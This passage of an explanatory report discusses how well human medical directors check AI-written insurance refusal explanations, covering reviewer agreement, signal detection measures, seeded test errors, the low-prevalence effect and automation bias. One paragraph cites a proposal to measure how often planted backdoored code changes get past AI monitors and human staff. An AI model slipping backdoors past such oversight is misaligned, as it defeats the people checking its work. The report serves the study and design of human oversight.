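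The clinicians agreed on 74% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.47 and an AC1 of 0.50. The two coefficients are close because the verdicts were fairly balanced. The kappa estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 50 answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 0.68.

One clinician approved 52% of the answers and the other 70%, so the more lenient clinician must have approved the answer in 11 of the 13 disagreements. The two seem to have applied different standards of caution rather than just making random errors. If they were an insurer's medical directors, a patient's outcome would depend partly on which of them received the file.

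The test material added to the disagreement. Afrasyab, who is also a physician, checked the 33 shortened conversations behind the 50 answers and judged that 14 could still be answered properly. Seven were administrative or rewriting tasks. Expressing uncertainty was not an appropriate criterion for these tasks, so reviewers had little basis for agreeing on whether an answer met it.

### Facts, quality and taste

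Experts agree more on whether an answer is correct than on most other qualities. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judged the correctness of answers from five AI models, and their average kappa was between 0.56 and 0.66 for each model. Agreement on question difficulty was much lower, with an alpha of 0.21.

Agreement on the overall quality of an explanation can be very poor. In *Performance Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Assisting Pathology Report Writing*, Kawai, Sakashita and colleagues (2026) had seven models explain 23 pathology reports for a newly arrived junior doctor. Five pathologists and three clinicians rated the explanations from 1 to 5. The highest single-reviewer ICC for any model was only 0.14 among pathologists and 0.23 among clinicians. Averaging each group's ratings raised the highest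 ICCs to 0.44 and 0.47.

The scale probably contributed to this, because it combined medical errors, structure, wording and the need for revision in one number. One pathologist could give a low score because they disliked the structure, and another because they noticed a medical mistake. Kawai and colleagues suspect that the ratings reflect both medical judgement and differences in stylistic taste.

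Engineers also differ in what they expect from an explanation. In *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026), five experts rated 27 explanations of what might be wrong with industrial equipment such as pumps and boilers. Weighted kappa between pairs of experts was only 0.22 to 0.28, largely because one expert rated very differently from the rest. Their comments showed that they disagreed about how detailed an explanation should be. De Silva and colleagues call this agreement moderate, but other researchers use the same word for a kappa of 0.47.

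Reviewers also show low agreement on text written by people. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), clinicians rated answers to diabetes questions without knowing who wrote them. The single-reviewer ICC for overall quality was 0.15 for the chatbot's answers and 0.05 for the clinicians' answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Having a doctor write the explanations instead of the AI system would not by itself make reviewers agree.

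### The same reviewer, weeks later

Experts also disagree with their own earlier ratings. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate research ideas in two rounds, a median of 23 days apart. The researchers did not know that one human-written idea would appear in both rounds. Between rounds, the ICC for that idea's overall quality was 0.59, and weighted kappa for individual criteria ranged from 0.28 for clarity to 0.63 for acceptability.

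The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the confidence interval included zero, so the evidence for a general drift towards leniency is weak, despite the paper's title. The evidence that individual ratings fluctuate is much stronger. One person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points before anyone could confidently call it a real change of opinion. The weight the researchers gave to criteria such as originality and clarity stayed roughly the same.

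Even a small change in reviewers' standards can mislead an organisation that compares ratings over time. Zhang and colleagues used the first round of ratings to adjust the AI system that selected the ideas. The AI ideas in the second round scored 0.29 points higher, but the rating of the idea that had not changed rose by 0.44 points, so the higher scores were not evidence that the system had improved. Similarly, if an insurer's directors approve more explanations after a software update, the explanations may be better or the directors may have become more lenient. Putting some old files back into the queue would help to distinguish the two, provided that the directors do not recognise them.

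Judgements about research ideas are probably less stable than checks of how long a patient took methotrexate, and may be closer to judgements about how serious a side effect was. A director whose own verdict might change within a month can't reliably agree with a colleague.

### Agreement from a shared source

Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance from the two reviewers' approval rates, but not for agreement that arises because the same text misled both reviewers.

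Suppose ten of 100 refusal explanations are defective. Five contradict the page of the record they cite. The other five are true but omit an exception, such as the liver damage that forced the arthritis patient to stop methotrexate. Two directors work separately, and each checks only the cited page. Both reject the five contradicted explanations and approve the other 95. Raw agreement is 100%, and kappa and AC1 are both 1, yet five patients wrongly lose their drug. Without the explanations, the directors might have searched the record in different ways, and one of them might have found the liver damage.

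The radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues suggests how large this effect could be. When GPT-4 put a wrong diagnosis at the top of a list and justified it wrongly, radiologists gave the same diagnosis 80% of the time. If two radiologists independently followed the advice at that rate, they would agree on the wrong diagnosis in 64% of such cases. When a wrong diagnosis was presented without the list, radiologists followed it 30.6% of the time, which would reduce agreement on the wrong diagnosis to about 9%. The 64% and 9% figures are projections from individual behaviour, since the experiment did not measure agreement between radiologists.

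AI reviewers can share errors too. Afrasyab also had four AI models judge the answers to the shortened conversations. Fleiss's kappa among them was 0.65, higher than the 0.47 between the two clinicians, although the AI judges rated a larger set of answers. The stricter clinician rejected eight of the 31 answers in the clinicians' sample that all four AI judges approved. An insurer that replaced its second director with several AI models might therefore increase agreement without catching more errors.

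An insurer could test how much of the agreement comes from the AI explanation by having some directors judge a sample of files using only the record and the policy. If directors who read the explanation agree with one another far more than with those who did not, the explanation is probably shaping their verdicts. Those verdicts might still be correct, so someone would have to examine the files on which the two groups differ.

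### Collecting ratings that mean something

A certification programme should have at least two directors review some of the same files without seeing each other's verdicts. A junior director who knows that the head of department has already signed may agree for reasons unrelated to the file. The programme should also hide which AI system or version wrote the explanation, in case the directors favour one.

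Each director should answer separate questions instead of giving one overall score, because separate answers show where the directors disagree. For the arthritis refusal, the questions could be whether the facts match the record, whether the policy supports refusal on those facts, and whether the record contains grounds for an exception. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated chatbots' emotional support on three criteria. Their weighted kappa ranged from 0.80 for soothing the user to 0.40 for endorsement, a difference that a combined score would have hidden.

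Agreement also depends on the answer categories. In *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025), three medical students rated each of 2,800 AI answers to patients' questions about their time in hospital. Fleiss's kappa was 0.35 on whether the answer addressed the question, 0.22 on its use of evidence from the medical record and 0.16 on its use of general medical knowledge. When the researchers merged "partially" with "yes", kappa for addressing the question rose to 0.55, because much of the disagreement had been about whether an answer was partial or full. A certification programme should be careful about merging these categories, because an explanation that is correct but omits the exception for liver damage could be "partially" right and still lead to a wrongful refusal.

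The directors should practise on pilot files and discuss their differences before they review real cases. This can reveal a director who applies the scale differently from the rest. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, one of the four raters consistently gave higher scores. Weighted kappa was about 0.69 between that rater and the other three, compared with 0.91 to 0.95 among those three. The programme should then measure agreement on new files, because directors may remember the answers to the ones they discussed.

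When two directors disagree on a real case, someone must decide it before the refusal takes effect. This could be a third director who can see the full record and both sets of reasons. The programme should keep the original verdicts, because agreement reached after discussion is not independent, and should not treat a majority as proof of the right answer. In Afrasyab's study, the majority verdict of the two clinicians and the author closely followed the author's own, because the author and one clinician agreed on 47 of the 50 answers.

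Some disagreement will remain even when reviewers share instructions and a calibrated scoring guide. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used both to rate 360 AI responses to messages about mental health. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was between 0.09 and 0.30, depending on the criterion, below the 0.40 that researchers often treat as a minimum. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses concerning suicide and self-harm.

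In interviews, the three psychiatrists gave coherent reasons for their ratings. One approach put safety first, another emphasised keeping the person engaged, and another focused on cultural context. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging the scores would produce a compromise between incompatible clinical philosophies. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each approach is, but the study does show that training and a detailed guide may not be enough to make reviewers agree.

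Insurers can rewrite their policies, so the policies should leave less room for such differences. Suppose one director accepts severe nausea as proof that a patient could not tolerate methotrexate, while another accepts only abnormal blood tests. Both have read the record correctly, and a third director could settle the case only by choosing an interpretation of the policy. The insurer should define intolerance in the policy, then review the earlier refusals that depended on the term.

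## Accuracy of reviewers and how to test it

A reviewer can certify a wrong explanation or reject a sound one. The detection rate is the share of wrong explanations that the reviewer rejects, and the false rejection rate is the share of sound ones rejected. An insurer has to measure both, because a medical director could detect every wrong explanation by rejecting everything. An explanation also counts as wrong if it is true but does not support the refusal, such as one that omits the arthritis patient's liver damage.

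Suppose a director with a detection rate of 40% and a false rejection rate of 2% reviews 1,000 explanations, of which 50 are wrong. The director catches 20 wrong explanations, misses 30, and rejects 19 of the 950 sound ones. Of the 961 explanations the director certifies, 30 (3.1%) are wrong. Without review, 5% would have been wrong.

Another director never opens a file and rejects 39 explanations at random. Since 5% of all explanations are wrong, about two of the rejected ones will be. Both directors have an override rate of 3.9%, so a regulator could not tell them apart from that figure alone, although the first caught ten times as many errors.

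### Skill and readiness to reject

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study uncertain decisions, distinguishes between a reviewer's ability to tell wrong explanations from sound ones and their readiness to reject explanations. In the theory's standard model, the reviewer feels some suspicion about each explanation and rejects it if the suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong explanations arouse more suspicion on average, but some sound ones arouse more than some wrong ones.

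Sensitivity, written *d′* and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong and for sound explanations, in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, describes the threshold. A higher *c* means that the reviewer is more reluctant to reject. Both follow from the two rates:

*d′* = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false rejection rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(detection rate) + *z*(false rejection rate)]

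The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For the first director, *z*(0.40) is −0.25 and *z*(0.02) is −2.05, so *d′* is 1.80 and *c* is 1.15. The formulas assume that suspicion varies as much among wrong explanations as among sound ones.

The table compares this director with two equally skilled directors who are more willing to reject, and with the one who rejects at random.

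| Reviewer | *d′* | *c* | Wrong ones caught (of 50) | Sound ones rejected (of 950) | Certified explanations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First director | 1.8 | 1.15 | 20 | 19 | 3.1% |
| Same skill, readier to reject | 1.8 | 0.38 | 35 | 95 | 1.7% |
| Same skill, much readier to reject | 1.8 | −0.38 | 45 | 285 | 0.7% |
| Random rejection | 0 | 1.76 | 2 | 37 | 5.0% |

An insurer might reasonably prefer 35 caught errors and 95 false rejections to the first director's results, because a false rejection means another look at the file, while a missed error can leave a patient without her drug. But if a training course raised the detection rate from 40% to 70% with this many false rejections, it would have made the directors more suspicious without making them more skilled. A director would need a *d′* of about 3.3 to catch 90% of the wrong explanations while still rejecting only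 2% of the sound ones.

### Finding the right answers

An insurer can calculate these rates only if it knows which explanations were wrong. Some errors come to light later, when a patient appeals or a new test contradicts the record. This evidence is easy to collect but misses many errors. Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that institutions respond to the errors their reviewers detect, and the others can grow unnoticed. In the example, the insurer knows of only 20 of the 50 wrong explanations. If the director became careless and detected only 20%, the insurer's records would show ten errors instead of 20, and managers might conclude that the AI system had improved. Appeals would reveal some of the rest, but few patients appeal a refusal.

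Hindsight can also distort counts of what reviewers miss. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, note that estimates of how many breast cancers radiologists miss range from 10% to 35%. The figure depends partly on whether the person rereading the old mammogram knows that a cancer appeared later.

A blind reference panel avoids this problem. Several experts decide each case from the full record and the policy, without seeing the director's verdict, and only then compare the AI's explanation with their own findings. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), a study of an AI system that scores teaching videos, illustrates why the order matters. A researcher settled the correct scores after reading both the experts' ratings and the AI's comments. The AI's scores differed from these by an average of 0.55 points on a five-point scale, but differed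 by 0.85 from the ratings of experts who had not seen its output.

Experts who review blind can also all miss the same error. One of the videos placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but the AI flagged the mistake. A panel could therefore read the AI's objections after recording its own verdicts.

Panels take a lot of expert time when errors are rare. If 5% of explanations are wrong, experts must review about 600 files to find 30 wrong ones. Seeding errors requires far fewer files. Someone introduces one known fault into a case that a panel has already verified. For example, the record might show 14 weeks of methotrexate while the explanation gives six. A harder error to catch would be an explanation that correctly gives six weeks for another patient but omits the liver damage recorded elsewhere in the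 file.

An insurer needs both types because seeded errors measure only how well reviewers detect errors of the same kind, as Gan and Gan (2026) warn in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. Omissions may be harder to detect. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI reviewers check them. The best system caught 71. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were deletions of information. Human reviewers may have different weaknesses, but an insurer that seeded only false numbers would not learn whether its reviewers also miss omissions.

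Planted errors can test a whole process as well as individual reviewers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI developers report the share of planted flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, that get past both AI monitors and human staff. An insurer could similarly insert a faulty explanation before the nurse's check and see whether anyone stops it before the letter goes out.

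### How many seeded errors a test needs

If a director catches 12 of 30 seeded errors, the best estimate of the detection rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 58%. At the lower end, the director would miss 37 or 38 of the 50 wrong explanations in the example, and at the upper end only 21. Larger tests narrow the range:

| Seeded errors | Caught | 95% interval for the detection rate |
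|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 | 25% to 58% |
| 100 | 40 | 31% to 50% |
| 400 | 160 | 35% to 45% |

The test also needs explanations verified as sound. If a director rejects two of 100, the interval for the false rejection rate runs from about 0.6% to 7%, or 5 to 67 rejections among 950 sound explanations.

Gan and Gan make a similar calculation for *d′*. If reviewers detect half of the errors and wrongly reject 5% of sound cases, a test with 100 seeded errors and 100 sound cases gives a *d′* of 1.6 with a standard error of about 0.25, so the true value could plausibly be between 1.2 and 2.1. Using 400 sound cases reduces the standard error to 0.16. When the false rejection rate is low, most of the uncertainty comes from the sound cases, so adding sound cases can help more than adding seeded errors.

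If an insurer seeds one file in every 100, a director has to review 3,000 files to meet 30 seeds. Ten directors could meet 30 seeds between them after reviewing 300 files each, but their combined result would be an average that could hide one director who misses every seed.

### Airports, breast screening and teaching videos

Airports have used seeded errors for years. Their X-ray machines insert stored images of guns, knives or bombs into the scans of passengers' bags, and the software records whether the security officer notices. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many airports apply an EU rule under which officers who fall below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening. Officers at the European airport in the study detected 88% of the projected threats.

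Other tests of baggage screeners have had much worse results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95%. The tests differed in many ways, so the gap does not show how much projected images inflate officers' scores. But it does mean that a high score on seeded threats is not enough to show that officers would find real ones. The detection rate also leaves out false alarms, so an officer could raise it by sending more bags for a manual search.

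Breast screening relies more on test sets, which are collections of mammograms with known outcomes that radiologists read outside their normal work. Programmes include BREAST in Australia and PERFORMS in the UK. Their results differ by type of cancer, which a single detection rate would hide. *Look how far we have come* summarises BREAST studies in which radiologists from low-income countries missed 55% to 75% of certain small, spiky tumours. Those from high-income countries had more trouble with rounded masses and uneven density, missing 31% to 37%. The review suggests that radiologists may not be used to looking for small tumours in countries where patients tend to arrive with advanced cancer. An insurer's directors may likewise be good at spotting the errors they meet most often, so the insurer should report detection rates separately for wrong facts, misread policies and omitted exceptions.

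The teaching-video study comes closer to certification, because its experts checked an AI's scores and the reasons given for them. Dong and colleagues changed some of the scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong and told them to verify its output, but didn't tell them about the planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct scores, a *d′* of about 1.1. At those rates, reviewers of the 1,000 explanations would catch 22 errors and reject 95 sound explanations.

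Detection depended on the size of the error. The experts caught 29% of scores that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts can use the AI critically. Their experts did trust wrong scores less than correct ones on average, yet more than half of the planted errors got past them. The study used only 12 videos and 26 valid planted errors, and judging a teaching video is more subjective than counting weeks of methotrexate. (The section "Review procedures that have been tried" covers a study of physicians working with a failing AI.)

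### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In the experiment that first drew wide attention to it, participants searched simulated X-ray images of baggage and missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

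Over nine months, Evans and colleagues slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary workload of 14 breast-imaging specialists at a large hospital. Biopsies had confirmed the cancers, and the other women had remained free of cancer for at least two years. The extra cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. The specialists missed 30% of the added cancers.

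Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session where half showed cancer. They missed only 12% of the cancers. All six radiologists found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one found each of the other eight. Most of the missed cancers were therefore visible to an expert who expected to find cancer often.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence, since the radiologists knew the laboratory session was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to explain the result, because doctors should be more motivated when they believe they are looking after real patients. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. By the formula above, *d′* was about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so in the clinic the radiologists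 may have been worse at telling the images apart as well as more reluctant to report a cancer.

Across many experiments, reluctance to report rare targets seems to matter more than reduced sensitivity. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not change consistently. Professionals showed about the same shift as novices. The average is probably too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when journals favour striking results.

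Researchers still disagree about the explanation. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses to lapses of attention. The effect also does not always occur. In experiments on spotting road hazards and cancerous blood cells that Caruso and colleagues review, it appeared only when participants received feedback on their answers.

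Reviewing an explanation also differs from searching an image. Comparing "6 weeks" with a pharmacy entry is more like checking an identity card against a face, and *You shall not pass* found a prevalence effect when participants looked for fake IDs. Deciding whether nausea counts as intolerance is a classification task, where the effect can reverse. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which one category became rarer. People who received no feedback began to include more borderline items in that category, while those told after each answer whether they were right became more reluctant to use it. Medical directors seldom receive such feedback, so they might become stricter on questions of judgement as wrong explanations become rarer. On factual checks, the evidence gives more reason to expect them to miss more errors.

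### Why frequent seeding can mislead

Seeding errors to measure detection makes errors more common, so the prevalence effect can cause the test to overstate how many errors a reviewer detects in ordinary work. Suppose that in ordinary work a director has the threshold in the first row of the table above and detects 40% of wrong explanations. The insurer then runs a test in which half of the explanations are wrong. The director becomes more suspicious, adopts the threshold in the second row and detects 70%. In 1,000 ordinary files with 50 wrong explanations, the insurer would expect the director to miss 15, but the director would miss 30.

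A field experiment confirmed that known-answer cases can change how people judge the rest. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, had 290 users of an app on which people compete to classify medical images look for cancerous blood cells. One third of the images had known answers, and users received feedback and prizes based on those. The cancerous share of the other images was always 20%. When the researchers raised the share among the known-answer images from 20% to 50%, users missed fewer cancerous cells among the other images and raised more false alarms.

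Permanent seeding might therefore protect patients, and the measured detection rate would be roughly right while it continued. But an insurer that seeds heavily for one month and then stops cannot apply that month's rate to the rest of the year, and it should not assume that its directors have become more skilled. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, used extra targets to raise prevalence from 4% to 44% in a laboratory version of breast screening. Their volunteers knew about the extra targets and still became more willing to report one. Compared with having two people check each image, both detection and false alarms tended to rise, without convincing evidence that the volunteers were better at telling images with targets from those without.

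Seeding can also direct attention towards the kinds of error it includes. In Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students searched displays for a T or an O, both of them rare. The researchers added trials with known targets and varied how many contained each letter. The more often a letter appeared in the added trials, the more its detection improved in the ordinary ones, and detection did not improve for a letter that never appeared in them. In a further experiment, eye tracking showed that participants looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had met more often, which may explain the difference. Directors who keep meeting seeded errors in week counts might similarly check week counts first, and their high score on seeded errors would then overstate how often they notice a missing exception.

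A low seeding rate limits these distortions, but what counts as low depends on how common real errors are. If 5% of explanations are wrong, adding one seeded error per 100 files raises the share of wrong explanations a director sees to about 6%. If only 0.5% are wrong, it triples that share to about 1.5%.

### Seeding live files

Reviewers may recognise a seed because it looks artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 airport security officers rate 600 projected threat images. They judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems were much less common when the software projected the threat into a bag instead of onto loose items in a tray. Officers who learn to look for such flaws could score well without getting better at finding weapons.

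Automatically altered medical text can have the same weakness. Afrasyab shortened health conversations by computer, and 24 of the 33 texts in the sample that clinicians judged broke off mid-word. A director who saw such a cut would suspect tampering before reading the record. Dong and colleagues screened their planted errors by hand and discarded eight of 34 as invalid.

An insurer could make its planted errors more realistic by copying errors that appeals have already exposed into other verified files. It could then ask directors who are not taking the test to guess which files contain planted errors. If they guess better than chance, the errors are too easy to recognise as planted and should be revised. The insurer should also retire planted errors after use, because directors talk to one another. It can tell directors that some files contain planted errors without saying which. The radiologists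 in the study by Evans and colleagues had consented to take part, and none reported recognising a planted case during their clinical work.

The most serious risk is that a seeded error affects a real patient. If the insurer replaces "14 weeks" with "6 weeks" in a live request and the director misses the change, the patient's request is wrongly refused. Evans and colleagues gave their planted mammograms fictitious names and identification numbers and blocked them from producing official reports. The software identified a case as planted only if a radiologist tried to file a final report of an abnormality.

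Certification needs to block the effects of a test case at a different point from breast screening. When a reader misses a planted test case in breast screening, the result is an all-clear for a woman who does not exist. In insurance, the result is a signed refusal, after which software may automatically send a letter, update a claims record or notify a doctor. The insurer should therefore use a duplicate file for a fictitious patient and block all of these actions whether the director signs or rejects it. The insurer must also exclude the file from its statistics and from any data used to train the AI system.

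Some explanations are unsuitable as planted errors because experts disagree on whether they are wrong. Dong and colleagues excluded planted errors on which expert consensus was unclear, so their 44% detection rate applies only to relatively clear-cut errors. Including disputed cases would make the score depend on whose opinion is treated as correct. In Afrasyab's study, the strictest of four AI judges accepted 66% of the answers, which looks lenient compared with the clinician who accepted 52% and strict compared with the one who accepted 70%.

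An insurer can leave disputed explanations out of the detection rate as long as it reports how many there were. If its panel splits on 100 of 1,000 files, a director's score on the other 900 does not show how well that director handles disputed cases, such as a patient who stopped methotrexate because of severe nausea. For the disputed files, the insurer can publish how often each director sides with the patient, without calling either verdict an error.

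## Approval without checking

The third premise of certification is that experts check the explanations they sign. A single signature can't confirm this, because a medical director who read the whole file and missed an error leaves the same signature as one who never opened it. A director's verdicts on many explanations of known quality can at least show whether the review affects which ones get approved.

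Rubber-stamping means approving nearly everything, at a rate that hardly depends on whether the explanation is right or wrong. For example, a director who reviews 900 sound explanations and 100 wrong ones might approve 98% of the sound ones and 97% of the wrong ones. The detection rate is then 3% and the false rejection rate is 2%, so patients with wrong explanations gain almost nothing from the review. Another director might approve 98% of the sound explanations and 60% of the wrong ones. That director still lets most errors through, but the 38-percentage-point gap means that the verdicts depend on something in the files.

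A high approval rate is part of the definition of rubber-stamping. A reviewer who rejects half of all explanations at random also approves sound and wrong ones at the same rate, but the insurer would soon notice the backlog.

### Honest error, deference and lack of power

A conscientious director who checks every file will still sign some wrong explanations, but over many files should approve them noticeably less often than sound ones. A test for rubber-stamping should count only errors that a competent person could discover from the material supplied. If the clinic itself recorded six weeks of methotrexate when the patient took it for 14, a director could read every page and still approve the refusal.

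Deference to a reliable system is harder to separate from rubber-stamping, because it can produce the same flat approval rate. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a psychology magazine article, describes a hypothetical system that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and doctors who diagnose 80% correctly. Doctors who cannot tell which outputs are wrong would make fewer mistakes by accepting them all. Their deference is justified if someone has tested the system on similar patients and the remaining errors are tolerable. But a signed statement that the doctor checked the explanation for a particular patient would still be untrue. An insurer that trusts its system this much should say that it relies on the tests and, where the law allows, leave out the signature.

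Doctors' own impressions are a poor substitute for such tests. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that hundreds of US hospitals adopted a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. A later evaluation covering 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not judge the model's overall performance.

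A director who cannot withhold approval may also approve everything, even after finding every error. An insurer could detect this by asking the director to judge the explanation separately from the decision on the drug. If the director distinguishes wrong explanations from sound ones but the drug refusals still go out, the fault lies with the organisation.

### Borderline cases

Some directors would be rubber-stamping for only some types of error. One who checks only the cited page may catch every contradicted fact and miss every omitted exception. If the two types are equally common, this director detects 50% of errors overall but gives the arthritis patient with liver damage no more protection than a director who opens nothing. The definition therefore works better when applied to each type of error separately.

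Another director reads every tenth file closely and signs the rest unread. If close reading catches 80% of errors, the director catches only 8% of errors across all files. An insurer could defend this as a spot check if it certified only the files the director had read, but the director signs every file, so nine out of ten are certified without being checked.

### The mammography experiment

Automation bias is the most studied cause of approval without checking. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for guiding follow-up. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each image. The system was simulated, so the experiment tested how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice and did not measure the effect of a real product.

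The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The last column of the table, calculated from the one before it, is an upper limit on the share of wrong suggestions that the radiologists followed, because some of their wrong ratings may have been their own mistakes.

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong | Wrong suggestions followed, at most |
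|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 75.2% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 54.5% |

When the suggestion was right, a correct rating meant agreeing with it, so the inexperienced radiologists followed 79.7% of the right suggestions. They may have followed as many as 80.2% of the wrong ones, so their agreement may not have depended on whether the system was right. The very experienced radiologists followed 82.3% of the right suggestions and at most 54.5% of the wrong ones, so they were clearly still judging the images, although they did poorly when the system was wrong.

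The effect is unlikely to be the same size in a hospital. The study had only five very experienced radiologists, and the percentages come from different mammograms, not the same ones with and without a suggestion. As Sánchez points out, a system wrong in 12 of 40 cases is also far worse than those in clinical use, and the ratings had no consequences for patients.

The bias may not be specific to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, presented as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Replacing the AI system's recommendation with a nurse's would therefore not necessarily make a medical director more critical.

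A missing AI prompt can also mislead experts. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. But an explanation that leaves out the liver damage poses a similar problem, because the reviewer has to notice something that the system did not point out.

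### Anchoring and long runs of correct output

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a starting point when forming a judgement. Automation bias can stop a director from opening the record at all, while anchoring affects how the director reads it. After seeing "6 weeks" in the explanation, the director might read the note "methotrexate stopped, liver values raised" as confirmation of the end date. A director who read the record first might see the same note as grounds for an exception. Anchored reviewers can therefore spend a long time on a file and still approve what they were shown.

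A long run of correct output gives reviewers a more reasonable motive to relax, since after 50 sound explanations the next one is probably sound too. But such a run is weaker evidence than it feels. If 5% of explanations contain errors, a set of 50 will contain none about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰). A director who detects only 40% of the errors will notice none about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). Missed errors therefore make the system appear more reliable, which gives the director less reason to check.

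*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that published the mammography experiment, reports that the radiologists' average reading time fell as the session went on. They may have become more practised or less careful, and reading time alone can't distinguish the two.

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, published in July, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians become more cautious about an AI system after seeing plenty of evidence against it. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. The AI had labelled 30 of them highly sensitive to a new treatment and 30 less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

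The patients' labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the treatment and 20% without it. In the second, the treatment had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. The physicians then rated the treatment's effectiveness for each labelled group from 0 to 100.

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Treated, "highly sensitive" | 89.3% | 78.3% |
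| Treated, "less sensitive" | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| True effectiveness for both groups | 50 | 0 |

Following the labels helped sustain physicians' belief in them. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the others, because more of them got the drug. Physicians could discover that the labels were wrong only by comparing treated patients across the two groups. In the second experiment, about 21 patients would recover in each group, so overall recovery no longer appeared to support the labels. The physicians still rated the useless treatment 20 points higher for the patients the AI had favoured.

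In the first experiment, neither the physicians' general attitude to AI nor their view of this system's reliability significantly affected how often they gave the treatment.

These results seem to conflict with the experiment by Jones and colleagues, in which feedback made people much more resistant to persuasion by a consistently wrong chatbot. The kind of feedback probably explains the difference. Participants in that experiment learned the correct answer each time, while the physicians had to infer the AI's errors from whether patients recovered, and any one patient might have recovered, or not, by chance. Medical directors are in a similar or worse position, because most refusals give them no outcome to learn from.

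Vinas and colleagues recruited participants through an online survey platform and relied on them to report their profession truthfully. The physicians had no patient histories, and nobody told them whether the AI system had been validated, so they may have assumed that it had. They also judged a treatment, not an explanation. The study is good evidence that medical training alone does not make people drop a wrong AI label, but it cannot show how often directors would approve a wrong explanation when they have the record to check it against.

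### Quotas, effort and fear of blame

The remaining causes come from the workplace, and they can affect even a director who knows that the system makes mistakes. Under a quota, the extra time spent on a careful review counts against the director. A monthly table comparing the directors' speed may have the same effect without an explicit target, because it shows how long a review took but not any wrongful refusal it prevented.

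Software can also make rejecting an explanation more work than approving it. If approval takes one click and rejection takes a written reason that cites the policy, the difference will matter little when the explanation is obviously wrong. It will matter more when the director has only a vague suspicion about why the methotrexate stopped after six weeks, because signing is the easier way to deal with doubt. In signal detection terms, the software raises the director's threshold for rejection without reducing their ability to tell good explanations from bad ones.

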